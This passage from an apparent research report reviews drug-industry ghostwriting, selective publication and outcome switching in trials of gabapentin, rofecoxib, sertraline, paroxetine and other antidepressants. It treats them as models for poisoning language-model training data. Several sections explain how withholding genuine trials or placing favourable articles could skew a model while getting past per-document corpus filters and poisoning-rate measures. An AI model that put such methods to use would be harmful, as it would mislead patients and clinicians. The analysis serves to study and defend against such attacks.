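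Reviewers at two journals criticised the study's manuscript, partly because they suspected company bias. But a contractor, Medical Action Communications, had already drafted a review that pooled the failed study with four others and found an overall benefit. The draft went to Pfizer with a list of its "key messages". The review appeared in January 2003 and did not mention the contractor. In another case, employees discussed how to present the results of the lead investigator, Dr Serpell, in emails headed "spinning Serpell". One employee asked how to make a comparison of studies "sound better than it looks on the graphs". Vedula and colleagues found spin in the publications of 8 of the 12 trials. Investigators outside the company were often eager to publish, even when the results were bad.

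Pfizer's publications committee had profiles of 115 journals and 80 conferences, including acceptance rates, speed, circulation and which databases indexed each journal. Trials with statistically significant results generally appeared in journals with larger circulations, partly because of the journals' own decisions. Pfizer first sent the Serpell trial to the *BMJ*, which had a listed circulation of 115,000, and reviewers there worried about the company employees among its authors. The trial was eventually published in *Pain*, which had a circulation of 7,660.

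A journal's circulation probably matters less for training data. PubMed lists abstracts from small journals alongside those from large ones, so a sponsor could not keep a bad result from a language model by publishing it in an obscure journal, but could still do so by not publishing it at all.

### Rofecoxib: borrowed names and missing tests

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx until September 2004, when it withdrew the drug because of links to heart attacks. In 2008, Ross and colleagues published a study in the medical journal *JAMA* that used court documents, mostly written between 1996 and 2004, to reconstruct how Merck had produced its articles on the drug. For trial reports, Merck employees prepared manuscripts, alone or with contractors, and then recruited academics, who were often listed as first or second author. For reviews, marketing staff planned the article and a contractor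 wrote it. The recruited academic was often listed as the sole author and could expect a fee.

Ross and colleagues also checked the disclosures in 96 published articles. Of the 24 trial reports, 22 acknowledged Merck's funding, but only half of the 72 reviews disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or a payment to the author. As with Wyeth, reviews were more useful than trial reports to a company that wanted to hide its involvement.

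Jeffrey Lisse, first author of the paper on one large trial, told a reporter that "Merck designed the trial, paid for the trial, ran the trial". He said Merck wrote the first draft and sent it to him to edit. McHenry adds that the published results left out the deaths of some participants. When asked about one of these deaths, Lisse replied that he had used the data Merck presented to him.

Some of the accusations were probably wrong. A writer in The Rheumatologist searched the same database and confirmed several of the examples, but found that the documents did not support others. One accused reviewer's name appeared in only one document, a grant request that someone else had sent to a different company a decade earlier and that only cited the reviewer's work. Another named author told American Medical News (2008) that he had played a substantial part in preparing his paper. Several of the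 *JAMA* authors had also been paid consultants to people suing Merck, which the journal disclosed. The documents are good evidence that Merck used the method, but the number of ghostwritten articles is less certain.

The second rofecoxib study, *Reporting mortality findings in trials of rofecoxib for Alzheimer disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008), examines deaths in two of Merck's trials of the drug in patients with Alzheimer's disease or milder cognitive problems. It compares what the company knew with what it sent to the FDA and what it published. The last row of the table gives the total deaths reported in the two journal articles.

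| Source of the figures | Deaths on rofecoxib | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 | 34 of 1,069 | 12 of 1,078 |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 29 of 1,067 | 17 of 1,075 |
| Articles published in 2004 and 2005, combined | 50 of 1,071 | 22 of 1,078 |

Merck's internal analysis compared patients by their assigned group, whether or not they kept taking the drug. In that analysis, the risk of death on rofecoxib was 2.99 times the risk on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 5.77). Merck gave the FDA an analysis that counted only deaths during treatment, in which the difference looked much smaller.

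The journal articles did report the numbers of deaths, which added up to more than twice as many on rofecoxib as on placebo. But neither article included a statistical test of the difference, and both concluded that the drug was "well tolerated". If a model were trained on the full text, its training data would include both the death counts and that phrase. The phrase is much easier to repeat, and later articles that cite a trial usually repeat its conclusion rather than its counts.

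Merck had already rejected such criticism before the two *JAMA* studies came out. Heinley (2006), writing for the company in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, called any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false" and said its marketing had been balanced and accurate.

### A journal made for Merck

Merck also paid for the *Australasian Journal of Bone and Joint Medicine*, a publication that looked like a journal. It consisted of reprinted articles and reviews that cited a single source, and most of these were favourable to Merck's products. The Scientist's *Elsevier published 6 fake journals* describes two issues from 2003, neither of which disclosed Merck's sponsorship. Both carried the imprint of Excerpta Medica, part of the scientific publisher Elsevier.

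In May 2009 the head of Elsevier's health sciences division admitted that its Australian office had produced a series of publications that "were made to look like journals and lacked the proper disclosures". The company at first named six titles from 2000 to 2005. The Scientist's *Elsevier tweaks custom pub rules* reports that it later revised this account and singled out the bone and joint journal among the Australasian titles.

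A sponsor with its own outlet has no editor or reviewer to persuade. The *Australasian Journal* still needed Elsevier's reputation to impress the doctors who received it, but a web crawler would collect the text regardless of the publisher's reputation.

### Sertraline: one contractor's share of the literature

On 29 January 1999, Current Medical Directions, a contractor in New York, prepared a status report for Pfizer on 85 articles about the antidepressant sertraline, which Pfizer sold as Zoloft. Some of the articles had complete first drafts but listed their authors as "to be determined". Healy and Cattell obtained the report through legal proceedings and published their analysis in 2003. They compared 55 of the listed articles, published between 1998 and 2000, with 41 other articles from 1998 on treatment with sertraline.

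| | Articles on the contractor's list | Other articles |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 55 | 41 |
| Average length in pages | 10.7 | 3.4 |
| Average number of authors | 6.6 | 2.95 |
| Average citations (articles from 1998) | 20.2 | 3.7, or 7.7 without letters |

The listed articles covered 25 clinical trials, and every one was favourable to Pfizer. Of the other 41 articles, 18 were positive, 20 negative and 3 ambiguous. Most of the negative ones described side effects. Only two of the 55 listed articles acknowledged help from a writer who was not an author.

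The most serious omission concerned suicidal behaviour in children. Six of the listed articles dealt with young patients, and together they mentioned one suicidal act, but the underlying patient group had six suicidal acts on sertraline and three further cases of suicidal thinking or behaviour. However, the contractor's list also included a review by a Pfizer employee that frankly discussed how the drug could cause agitation and how that could lead to suicide.

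Lagnado, a professional writer for drug companies who had never worked for Pfizer, pointed out the study's weaknesses in an accompanying editorial, *Increasing the trust in scientific authorship* (2003). Nobody knew how much the named authors had contributed to either group of articles. The listed articles included far more randomised trials, which might by itself explain the citations, and their authors had published more, giving them more opportunity to cite themselves. Healy and Cattell noted that 13 of the 55 seemed to have neither a company author nor an agency writer. A contractor was coordinating the 55 articles, and an unknown number of them were ghostwritten.

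Those doubts don't affect the page counts, which matter for training data because what a model learns depends on the amount of text rather than the number of articles. Twenty of the listed articles came out in 1998, a third of that year's 61. At the average lengths, they would have filled about 214 pages and the other articles 139, so the contractor handled roughly three-fifths of that year's text. A poisoning rate calculated across a whole corpus would be tiny for such a campaign, even though it supplied most of the text on its subject.

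### Letters, case reports and the selling of a disease

Other companies used shorter pieces of writing. McHenry describes how SmithKline Beecham, the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine, responded when its rival Eli Lilly drew attention to the drug's withdrawal effects. A public relations firm, Ruder Finn, ghostwrote several letters to one journal in the names of different experts. One appeared in modified form in 1998, and SmithKline Beecham then recommended it to its sales force as a resource.

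SmithKline Beecham also set up a programme called CASPPER, short for Case Study Publications for Peer Review. Sales representatives looked for doctors who had had good results with paroxetine and put them in touch with a medical writer, who helped them write a case report. The company budgeted for 50 articles in 2000. The doctors did not need to be famous, and their experiences may have been genuine, but the company chose which ones to collect.

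Wyeth had also used much the same approach for fen-phen, a diet drug combination. It paid Excerpta Medica $200,000 to draft ten articles promoting obesity treatment, or $20,000 each, the price DesignWrite charged for a hormone review in 1996. Wyeth's broader public relations campaign presented obesity as dangerous enough to justify the drugs' risks. The company withdrew fen-phen in 1997 after reports of heart valve damage.

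### Who gained from the articles

McHenry puts contractors' usual charges at $18,000 to $40,000 per manuscript, depending on the number of drafts and on extras such as advisory meetings. One survey counted 182 such companies in the United States in 2001. Contractors also organised conferences and doctors' training courses, often for the same clients, so one that produced an article unhelpful to a client could lose much more than the fee for that article.

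The named authors received little for the articles themselves. The fee for a gabapentin article was $1,000, but some doctors earned far more from the same company in other ways. One moderator of Parke-Davis teleconferences received $176,100 over four years. The main STEPS report had nine authors, six of whom had taken part in a combined 263 company activities. Stern and Lemmens (2011), in *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting*, point out that an article can also help an academic win promotion or a grant and become more credible as an expert witness. A professor could gain these benefits by spending a few hours reading and correcting a draft.

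Journals earned money from reprints, the copies of articles that companies buy for their sales representatives to hand out. McHenry reports that orders of thousands or tens of thousands are common and that reprints for a best-selling drug can exceed a million. The device maker Cyberonics ordered 10,000 copies of a favourable article on its nerve stimulator. The article's lead author edited the journal that published it and headed Cyberonics' advisory board. Richard Horton, editor of *The Lancet*, wrote in 2004 that journals had become "information laundering operations for the pharmaceutical industry".

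Parke-Davis gained a larger market. If nine in ten gabapentin prescriptions were off-label, the uses it could not legally promote accounted for about nine times as many prescriptions as the approved one. As Vedula and colleagues caution, nobody can tell how much the articles themselves added to this growth, which is also true of Wyeth. But a Parke-Davis trainer told staff that "nothing gets a doc more interested in a drug than a study".

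### What the penalties punished

In 2004 Pfizer pleaded guilty over the promotion of gabapentin and paid $430 million. Of this, $24.6 million went to Franklin, according to *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts*. *Compromising the Medical Literature* reports that the company also settled with the attorneys general of all 50 states and the District of Columbia, who had accused it of breaking consumer protection laws. The $430 million would have bought nearly 24,000 articles at the highest price Parke-Davis paid for one.

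Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion, more than eleven times as much as Pfizer, to settle lawsuits over Vioxx, according to Fierce Pharma's *JAMA: Merck paid docs for bylines*. Neither settlement punished false bylines as such. Merck's was for injuries, and Pfizer's was for promoting unapproved uses. The complaint in Pfizer's case did mention doctors who had put their names on ghostwritten articles, but as one part of an illegal sales campaign.

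Stern and Lemmens explain why such penalties are rare. Journals may be unable to investigate authorship, and they profit from reprints. Universities hesitate because the accused are often successful and powerful, and because the practice resembles others they tolerate. For example, heads of laboratories commonly put their names on papers they contributed little to, so an inquiry into one ghostwritten article could spread to much of the department. The bodies that license doctors are more used to handling bad treatment and financial fraud, and critics accuse them of protecting the profession.

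Stern and Lemmens propose using the courts instead. Many journals require every author to confirm in writing that they contributed substantially to the work, helped to draft or revise the article, and approved the final version. Stern and Lemmens argue that a named author who signs this falsely commits fraud, and that the journal's subscribers could sue together under RICO, an American law against organised racketeering. In their example, a subscription costs $100 and provides 100 articles, so one ghostwritten article costs each subscriber $1, which RICO would triple to $3 in damages.

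*Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* doubts that any law firm would take on so much work for so little money. It recommends adding named authors as defendants when injured patients are already suing the manufacturer. By early 2012, plaintiffs' lawyers had begun to name contractors, including Excerpta Medica, but the article reports no known case against a named author.

Another possible route is the False Claims Act, which punishes people who cause the government to pay false bills, with penalties of up to $11,000 per claim plus triple damages. In *Strom v. Scios*, the government alleged that a company had sponsored ghostwritten articles to encourage unapproved use of the drug Natrecor. The court held that the allegations, if proved, would be enough for a case. But the articles mattered because their medical claims were allegedly unjustified, which Stern and Lemmens concede will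 often be hard to prove. Many of Wyeth's cautious sentences would have been hard to challenge on that ground.

The US Supreme Court has taken a stricter view at least once. In 1926 employees of the Hartford-Empire company wrote an article praising its method of moulding glass and persuaded the president of a glass workers' union to sign it. Hartford used the article to obtain a patent and later to win a lawsuit against a competitor. When the company's role in writing it was discovered, Hartford argued that the article was accurate and that nobody could show it had decided the case. The Court rejected both arguments in 1944. It wrote that "Truth needs no disguise" and that Hartford could not credibly deny the article had worked after going to such trouble to publish it.

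That ruling applies to deception of a court, so it would cover a drug company that cited its own ghostwritten article in its defence, but not one that only published the article. It might not cover a company that placed articles to influence a language model either. The penalties in the drug cases depended on a link to unlawful sales or injured patients, which would be harder to establish if a doctor had got the claim from a model trained on thousands of sources.

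### The companies whose files are public

Wyeth was clearly not alone. Its prices, contractors and use of professors' names closely resemble those in other cases, but these parallels do not establish that such campaigns were normal. Landefeld and Steinman, two of the researchers who studied gabapentin, called its marketing typical of the industry (UCSF, 2009). Ross told American Medical News that he did not think Merck was the only company doing this. These are informed opinions, but neither is based on a representative sample of companies.

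*What did the scientific literature learn from internal company documents*, a review of research on these documents, found that most of them came from lawsuits and that they cover only a handful of products. Outsiders seldom see such documents without a lawsuit. *Medical Ghost-Writing* lists the uncommon events that bring a case to light: a whistleblower, a court order or an academic who refuses an invitation to sign. McHenry adds that American companies can use trade secret law to keep most of their documents secret even after they are sued.

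The people who chose and interpreted the court documents were rarely neutral, either. Plaintiffs submitted most of the gabapentin documents that Steinman and colleagues used, and three of the four researchers had served as unpaid expert witnesses on Franklin's side. Thomas Greene, whose law firm represented Franklin, gave money to start the public archive and co-wrote the study by Vedula and colleagues. Both groups disclosed these connections, and other people can check their quotations against the archive.

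This selection could make the industry look worse or better than it was. Companies that injured patients or openly broke the rules on promotion were more likely to be sued, so the average company may have behaved better. But a company that put less in writing, or treated its employees well enough to keep them quiet, would be missing from the record however it behaved. This second possibility is more troubling when using these cases to predict a poisoner's behaviour, because the most careful campaigns are the least likely to have left evidence. Even with gabapentin, where an insider went to court during the campaign, ten years passed before the public could search the papers online.

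## Comparing trial records with journals: what was left out

Court documents become public only when somebody sues, but regulators routinely keep records of drug trials. Researchers can use these records to find what journals left out. They take a list of trials from a regulator or public registry, look for a journal article on each one, and compare the article's main result with the result on file.

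The FDA's files suit this method well. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug. The protocol must state in advance how the company will collect and analyse the data, and must name the primary outcome, the measure that decides whether the trial succeeded. The company later submits its raw data, and the agency's statisticians check the analysis. This makes it very hard to hide a failed trial from the FDA or to replace the primary outcome with a more favourable one afterwards. Journals had no such safeguard for most of the period these studies cover.

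### What happened to 74 antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the published literature. Turner had once reviewed drugs for the agency. The FDA reviews covered 74 short-term, placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 adult patients. For the eight older drugs, the researchers used paper copies of the reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests.

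The researchers searched PubMed, the reference lists of review articles and a large register of controlled trials. If they found no article for a trial, they contacted the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter with a deadline. Few of the articles they found named a primary outcome, so they used the first comparison with placebo in the results.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
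|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The questionable group includes trials that missed their primary outcome but had significant results on several others. A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive. Trial size does not explain which trials were not published, since the unpublished ones had a median of 146 patients and the published ones 153.

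Turner and colleagues also calculated an effect size for each drug, which is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The overall effect was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the full FDA data, so the articles overstated the benefit by about a third. They overstated it for all 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%.

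Another of their figures lets us split this inflation into two parts. The effect is 0.37 when calculated from the FDA's numbers for only the trials that reached a journal. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore raised the effect from 0.31 to 0.37, which is roughly three-fifths of the inflation. The way the articles presented the remaining trials raised it from 0.37 to 0.41. Much of that second rise presumably came from the 11 recast trials. Nine of those articles left out the failed primary outcome, and two put it below a more favourable result.

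Each drug still beat placebo when the researchers pooled all of its FDA trials, and a single trial without a significant result doesn't prove that a drug is useless. The researchers also ignored articles that covered several trials, so they probably counted a few trials as unpublished even though those articles had reported them.

### Ten trials, six of them in a drawer

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal, one of Turner's co-authors, had named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a company runs ten trials of a weak antidepressant, all the same size, and measures how many points better than placebo the drug does on a depression scale. The results, from worst to best, are:

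−1, −0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3, 3

The average benefit across the ten trials is 1 point. The trials are all sound, and their results vary about as much as they would by chance if each trial had 150 patients and the patients' scores had a standard deviation of 8 points.

The company publishes the best four and leaves the other six unpublished. The published results are 1.5, 2.5, 3 and 3, which also add up to 10, but a reader now divides by four instead of ten and gets 2.5 points. Neither the reader's calculation nor any of the articles contains an error. If the company then publishes one of the zero results as well, and leads with a secondary measure on which the drug did 2 points better, the average falls to 2.4, but all five published trials now look favourable.

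A language model learns what documents tend to say and how often they say it, rather than calculating an average in this way. The published trials also prompt most of the later text. If ten articles cite each of the original four, the corpus gains 40 favourable mentions and nothing about the six unpublished trials. A model that learned all of this text accurately would be about as wrong as the reader.

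Forgery would be a much slower way to get the same result. Suppose all ten real trials are public, and someone adds *n* fake ones that each show a benefit of 3 points. To bring the average up to 2.5, they need

(10 + 3*n*) / (10 + *n*) = 2.5

which gives *n* = 30. In this example, withholding six real reports distorts the average as much as inventing thirty.

### Newer drugs

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, covering 30 trials and 13,747 patients. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, 7 (47%) were openly reported in journals as failures. The researchers put the figure for the older drugs at 11% (4 of 37), though the 2008 article has 3 of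 36.

Effect-size inflation also shrank, from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. They think new rules on registering trials and reporting results played a major part in the improvement, but add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought about much of it anyway.

Journals' reporting of trials differed a good deal among the four drugs. Vortioxetine had four negative trials and levomilnacipran one, and journals reported all five as negative. Vilazodone was close to the invented example. The FDA knew of seven vilazodone trials, two positive and five negative. Journals published both positive trials and none of the negative ones. The drug's effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's data.

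The makers of desvenlafaxine combined two failed trials in a single article. When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's figures for the two trials, they got an effect of 0.10, well within the range of chance. But the article also replaced the planned method of handling patients who dropped out, and with the new method the pooled result was significant. The article reports the two separate failures starting on the fifth page of its results, but the abstract omits them, so training a model on PubMed's abstracts would leave them out.

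The comparison stops with drugs from 2013, and reporting may have improved or worsened since. In *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* (November 2026), Kennedy argues that a more recent trial, which the agency judged negative, appeared in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* as a resounding success. Kennedy is a doctor who reports spending over 200 hours on FDA papers, trial documents and legal filings, and the journal has also printed a letter from Kennedy about the trial. One trial can't show that the trend has reversed, but this one suggests that a prominent journal can still print the kind of article Turner found in 2008.

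### Reboxetine

Including the unpublished trials of reboxetine, an antidepressant that Pfizer sold in much of Europe, changed the answer to whether the drug worked at all. *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (Eyding et al., 2010), an assessment for the German institute that advises on the value of medicines, identified 13 trials with 4,098 patients. Data on 74% of those patients had never been published in a journal, and Pfizer at first declined to supply it in full.

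The published trials had overstated reboxetine's advantage over placebo by as much as 115%. With all the data included, patients on reboxetine were not significantly more likely to recover from depression than patients on placebo, and more of them stopped treatment because of side effects. They also did worse than patients on rival drugs such as fluoxetine. Eyding and colleagues concluded that the drug was ineffective and potentially harmful, although a careful review of the journals a year earlier would have given reason to recommend it.

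### Switched outcomes in the gabapentin trials

A company can also publish a failed trial but change what counts as its main result. If a trial measures ten unrelated things and the drug affects none of them, the chance that at least one comparison will look statistically significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Naming the primary outcome in advance guards against this, as long as the article reports that same outcome as primary.

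In *Outcome Reporting in Industry-Sponsored Trials of Gabapentin for Off-Label Use* (2009), Vedula, Bero and colleagues, who later traced Pfizer's publication strategy for the drug, compared the journal articles for the 12 published trials with the protocols and internal reports. In 8 of the 12, the primary outcome in the article differed from the one in the protocol.

The protocols for these trials listed 21 primary outcomes. The articles omitted six of them and reported four as secondary outcomes. They presented 28 primary outcomes, 12 of which were new. Each number in such an article can be correct, and a reader who has only the article can't tell that somebody chose the measure after seeing the results.

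### Paroxetine and Study 329

The longest dispute over a recast trial concerns Study 329, which tested SmithKline Beecham's antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in adolescents. *Efficacy of paroxetine in the treatment of adolescent major depression* (2001), by the psychiatrist Martin Keller and 21 co-authors, reports that 275 patients took paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or placebo for eight weeks. The two primary outcomes were the average change in score on the Hamilton scale, a standard rating of depression, and the share of patients whose score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below.

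The article concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for patients aged 12 to 18, but the drug had not done significantly better than placebo on either primary outcome. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), SmithKline Beecham's successor, acknowledges this in a summary on its French website, quoted in *You Say Retractable, We Say Intractable* (Healy, 2026). The summary still describes paroxetine as beneficial, mainly because four of six secondary measures significantly favoured it.

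In *Restoring Study 329* (2015), Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial using its original data. MDedge reported that they found no significant difference between paroxetine and placebo on any primary or secondary outcome specified in advance. On the Hamilton scale, scores fell by an average of 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo. GSK and Le Noury's team evidently disagree about which secondary measures the trial had planned. Earlier critics had accused Keller's team of adding new measures and blurring the distinction between primary and secondary ones.

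Healy, who co-authored the reanalysis and writes as a campaigner, says it also found more suicidal behaviour on paroxetine than the company had reported. In *Reanalysis of Paxil study sparks new round of criticism* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2015), Keller stood by the original conclusions and cited two outside experts who did not think the reanalysis overturned them.

Study 329 was one of three trials of paroxetine in young people that GSK gave the FDA in 2002. By Healy's account, the company told the agency that all three were negative. The other two did not appear in a journal until 2006. *An international, multicenter, placebo-controlled trial of paroxetine in adolescents* found no significant benefit on either of its primary outcomes. *Paroxetine treatment in children and adolescents with major depressive disorder* (2006) reported a trial that had finished in 2001. For almost five years,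 Study 329 was the only one of the three with a full report in a journal, and that report described the drug as effective.

In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including an allegation that it had helped to prepare and distribute a misleading journal article on Study 329. The *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry*, which had published the article, took no visible action for another 13 years. In September 2025 George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented families of children who died by suicide after taking Paxil, sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier. On 30 September the journal added an expression of concern, a notice telling readers that the article is under question.

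The article had by then been cited 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). Peter Doshi, an editor at *The BMJ*, complained that the expression of concern does not explain what the concerns are. Someone who added both documents to a training corpus would be adding the article's full conclusion without any explanation of what might be wrong with it.

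*Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed Murgatroyd's suit in March 2026 because Murgatroyd had not shown that a journal article counts as a consumer product. He may file again. The journal's review was still open then, and in July Healy wrote that the journal had not retracted the article and that Murgatroyd was preparing another suit. So 25 years after publication, the article remains in the literature with a warning attached. Its authors deny a further charge that a professional writer produced it.

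### Deliberate withholding and ordinary neglect

These comparisons cannot show why a particular trial is missing. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2008 that they could not tell whether companies and researchers had failed to submit the missing trials, journals had rejected them, or both. Rosenthal's complaint in 1979 was about researchers in general, who are quicker to publish positive results than negative ones. Editors and reviewers may well share this preference, so the literature can become badly skewed without anyone intending it.

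The journalist Sharon Begley thought Turner was too kind to the companies. Her column *Antidepressants beware the file drawer effect* argues that there are so many journals that virtually any study can get published somewhere. That is a fair point about what a determined company could have done, but it doesn't prove that the companies were hiding anything, because people also give up on a paper after a rejection or two.

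The newer drugs lend Begley's view some support. Journals published all four negative trials of vortioxetine, so it would be odd if they had rejected all five negative trials of vilazodone. But none of those five has a registry number, although the two successful vilazodone trials do, so the failed trials may date from before registration was usual. Companies also abandon drugs and sell them, and nobody may be left with much interest in writing up an old failure.

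Evidence of intent has to come from inside the company. For gabapentin, it comes from the marketing manager's email about a paper that the company did not want published because the results were negative. For Study 329, it comes from an October 1998 document, described by Healy, in which SmithKline Beecham staff recognised that neither this trial nor one of the others showed paroxetine working in young people. For commercial reasons, they planned to publish the good parts of Study 329. Without this document, which became public at an FDA hearing in 2004, readers might have attributed the switch of outcomes to the investigators' enthusiasm.

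An unpublished trial has the same effect on a reader or a model whether somebody withheld it deliberately or just never wrote it up. The difference matters for judging who might withhold trials on purpose, and the innocent explanation is useful to a sponsor who does. Unlike a forged trial, which is evidence of fraud once somebody detects it, a withheld trial looks like thousands of others that researchers were too busy or too disappointed to write up.

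### Distortion without a false document

The filters that clean a training corpus mostly check one document at a time. Even a filter that could compare every number in an article with the trial's own data would accept the four published trials in the invented example and an accurate report of either of vilazodone's two successes. It might catch some of the 11 recast trials in the 2008 study, but only if it also had their protocols. Rejecting all 11 articles would leave 40 published trials, 37 of them positive (92.5%), so the corpus would still give almost the same impression.

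Looking at all the published articles together does not necessarily reveal what was left out either. Reviewers often test for missing trials with a funnel plot, a chart of each trial's result against its size or precision. If small trials with poor results are missing, the chart tends to look lopsided. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* applied this test to the published trials from Turner's 2008 study and found no sign of missing trials for any of the 12 drugs. Yet 60% of the sertraline trials and 67% of the bupropion trials were unpublished.

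The gap could be found only because the FDA had a separate list of trials. To find such gaps in a corpus, a developer would need a list of the trials that should be there, and would then have to search for those with no matching document. That would show only which trials were missing. To tell which way their absence biased the corpus, the developer would also need their results, which the FDA had but many registries long did not.

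Retraction has a similar weakness as a way of correcting the record, because a withheld trial has no article to retract. In June 2026, academic authors retracted their *New England Journal of Medicine* paper on a trial of Tavneos, an Amgen drug. *NEJM paper on Tavneos pivotal trial retracted by academic authors* (Moran, 2026) reports that the results of nine patients were reassessed after the researchers knew which treatment each had received. The retraction is a counterexample to Healy's claim, made two weeks later, that company articles don't get retracted. But the fault was in a specific paper, which its authors could withdraw.

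Withholding also falls outside the usual definition of data poisoning, which involves placing text. A sponsor who withholds six reports has placed nothing, so the poisoning rate for those six is zero. If the sponsor published the other four to influence a model, that would be placing text, but all of it would be genuine research. Anyone who measures an attack by the amount of false material in a corpus would miss this one.

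Withholding evidence works only for whoever produces most of it, which for a new drug is usually the manufacturer. An outsider can't remove other people's articles from the web and has to add text instead. The effect of withholding fades as other people run their own trials or obtain the missing ones. Journals have also published some corrections. Turner's articles are probably in the training data of a model trained on the medical literature, so the model could warn users that published trials exaggerate the benefits of antidepressants.

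For most drugs, nobody has compared the trial records with the journals, and sometimes no regulator has a full list of the trials. The FDA's files cover trials that a company means to use in an application, and under its publication strategy for gabapentin, Parke-Davis did not plan to submit one. The lawsuits are the only reason researchers found out which of those trials were missing from the journals and which outcomes had changed.

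## Surveys and citation tracing: how common ghostwriting is and how late it is found

Lawsuits expose ghostwriting only at companies that are sued, and clinical trial records show which results went unpublished but not who wrote the published articles. Researchers have mostly studied how common ghostwriting is by surveying authors. A few have studied how long its influence lasts by tracing the papers, official documents and web pages that cite an exposed article.

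### What authors admit

Flanagin and colleagues (1998) surveyed corresponding authors who had published articles in six medical journals in 1996, and 809 replied. Wislar and colleagues (2011) repeated the survey for articles from 2008 and got 630 replies. Both teams looked for ghost authors, who did substantial work without being named, and honorary authors, whose contributions were too small to justify being named.

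| Articles with | Published in 1996 | Published in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| A ghost author | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| An honorary author | 19.3% | 17.6% |
| Either or both | 29.2% | 21.0% |

Most of the articles in the bottom row had only an honorary author, who might be a head of department with no link to any company. Yet people usually quote this row, and Levin uses it in *What's in a name?*, an investigation for the American news organisation FairWarning, to argue that there must be a great many ghosted articles. Even the top row is too broad to measure commercial ghostwriting, because a ghost author could be a junior researcher or a statistician whose colleagues left them off the author list.

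The fall between the two surveys is also hard to interpret because the sample of journals changed. The 1996 sample included three smaller journals that published supplements. One of them was the *American Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology*, which later printed Eden's paper for Wyeth. The 2008 sample came entirely from high-impact journals.

Self-reports probably understate ghostwriting, because a true answer from someone who signed the paper may amount to a confession. About three in ten authors didn't reply, and others would sincerely deny having a ghost. Eden, for example, still says that nobody ghostwrote his paper, so he would presumably have answered no. If only half of the authors with a ghost admitted it, the true share in 2008 would have been about 16%.

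The surveys also covered only journals. A 2004 marketing plan for the antidepressant Lexapro, which Levin quotes, proposed articles "developed by (or ghostwritten for)" prominent doctors. Two or three were to appear in trade journals, in consumer publications and on the internet. A web crawler would collect many such pages, and nobody seems to have estimated how many of them were ghostwritten.

### Protocols, and an estimate of 40%

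Gøtzsche and colleagues (2007) compared trial protocols with the published articles instead of asking authors. Their sample was 44 company-initiated trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 33 of the trials (75%), they found that someone who had written the protocol, analysed the data or written the manuscript was not named anywhere in the article. The total rose to 40 trials (91%) when they also counted people who qualified as authors but were only acknowledged.

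In 31 of the trials, the missing people they identified were statisticians. A statistician may not have written any of the article, so 75% is not the rate of ghostwriting in the usual sense. It does suggest that someone inside the company often controlled the analysis, and the gabapentin trials showed how much that can matter.

The gap between 75% and 91% depends on whether someone named only in the acknowledgements counts as a ghost author. Levin reports that Sally Laden, a contractor's employee, drafted the article on Study 329, the paroxetine trial in adolescents. The article's first author, Martin Keller, wrote to her, "You did a superb job with this", and enclosed what he called "rather minor changes". The printed article acknowledged Laden for "editorial assistance", so she would not be a ghost author under the narrower Danish definition.

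The survey figures and the Danish ones could both be right, because the surveys covered all sorts of articles, including many that no company had paid for, while the Danish study covered only company trials.

*Ghosts in the Machine*, a chapter of *Ghost-Managed Medicine*, gives a later and bolder estimate that roughly 40% of articles on patented drugs belong to a company's publication plan. The estimate is based on the few drugs with good records, including sertraline and rofecoxib, which were heavily promoted and whose makers ended up in court. It also counts every article a company managed, whether or not a ghostwriter drafted it.

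Another number in the chapter gives some reason for caution about the 40% figure. Medical journals had published more than 3,200 articles on one best-selling drug, and 40% of those would be about 1,300. The known lists for sertraline and rofecoxib, though incomplete, are far shorter, at 85 and 96 articles.

The chapter's other claim, that companies manage thousands of articles a year, seems better supported. More than fifty agencies advertised publication planning online, and some handled many hundreds of manuscripts a year. One of the field's two professional associations had over 1,000 members. One planner described a campaign of more than a hundred manuscripts and conference presentations.

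However, an average across all of medicine is a poor guide to any one product. Someone trying to change a model's output about a new drug needs a large share of the text on that drug, and one contractor handled about three-fifths of a year's pages on sertraline.

### The case for professional writers

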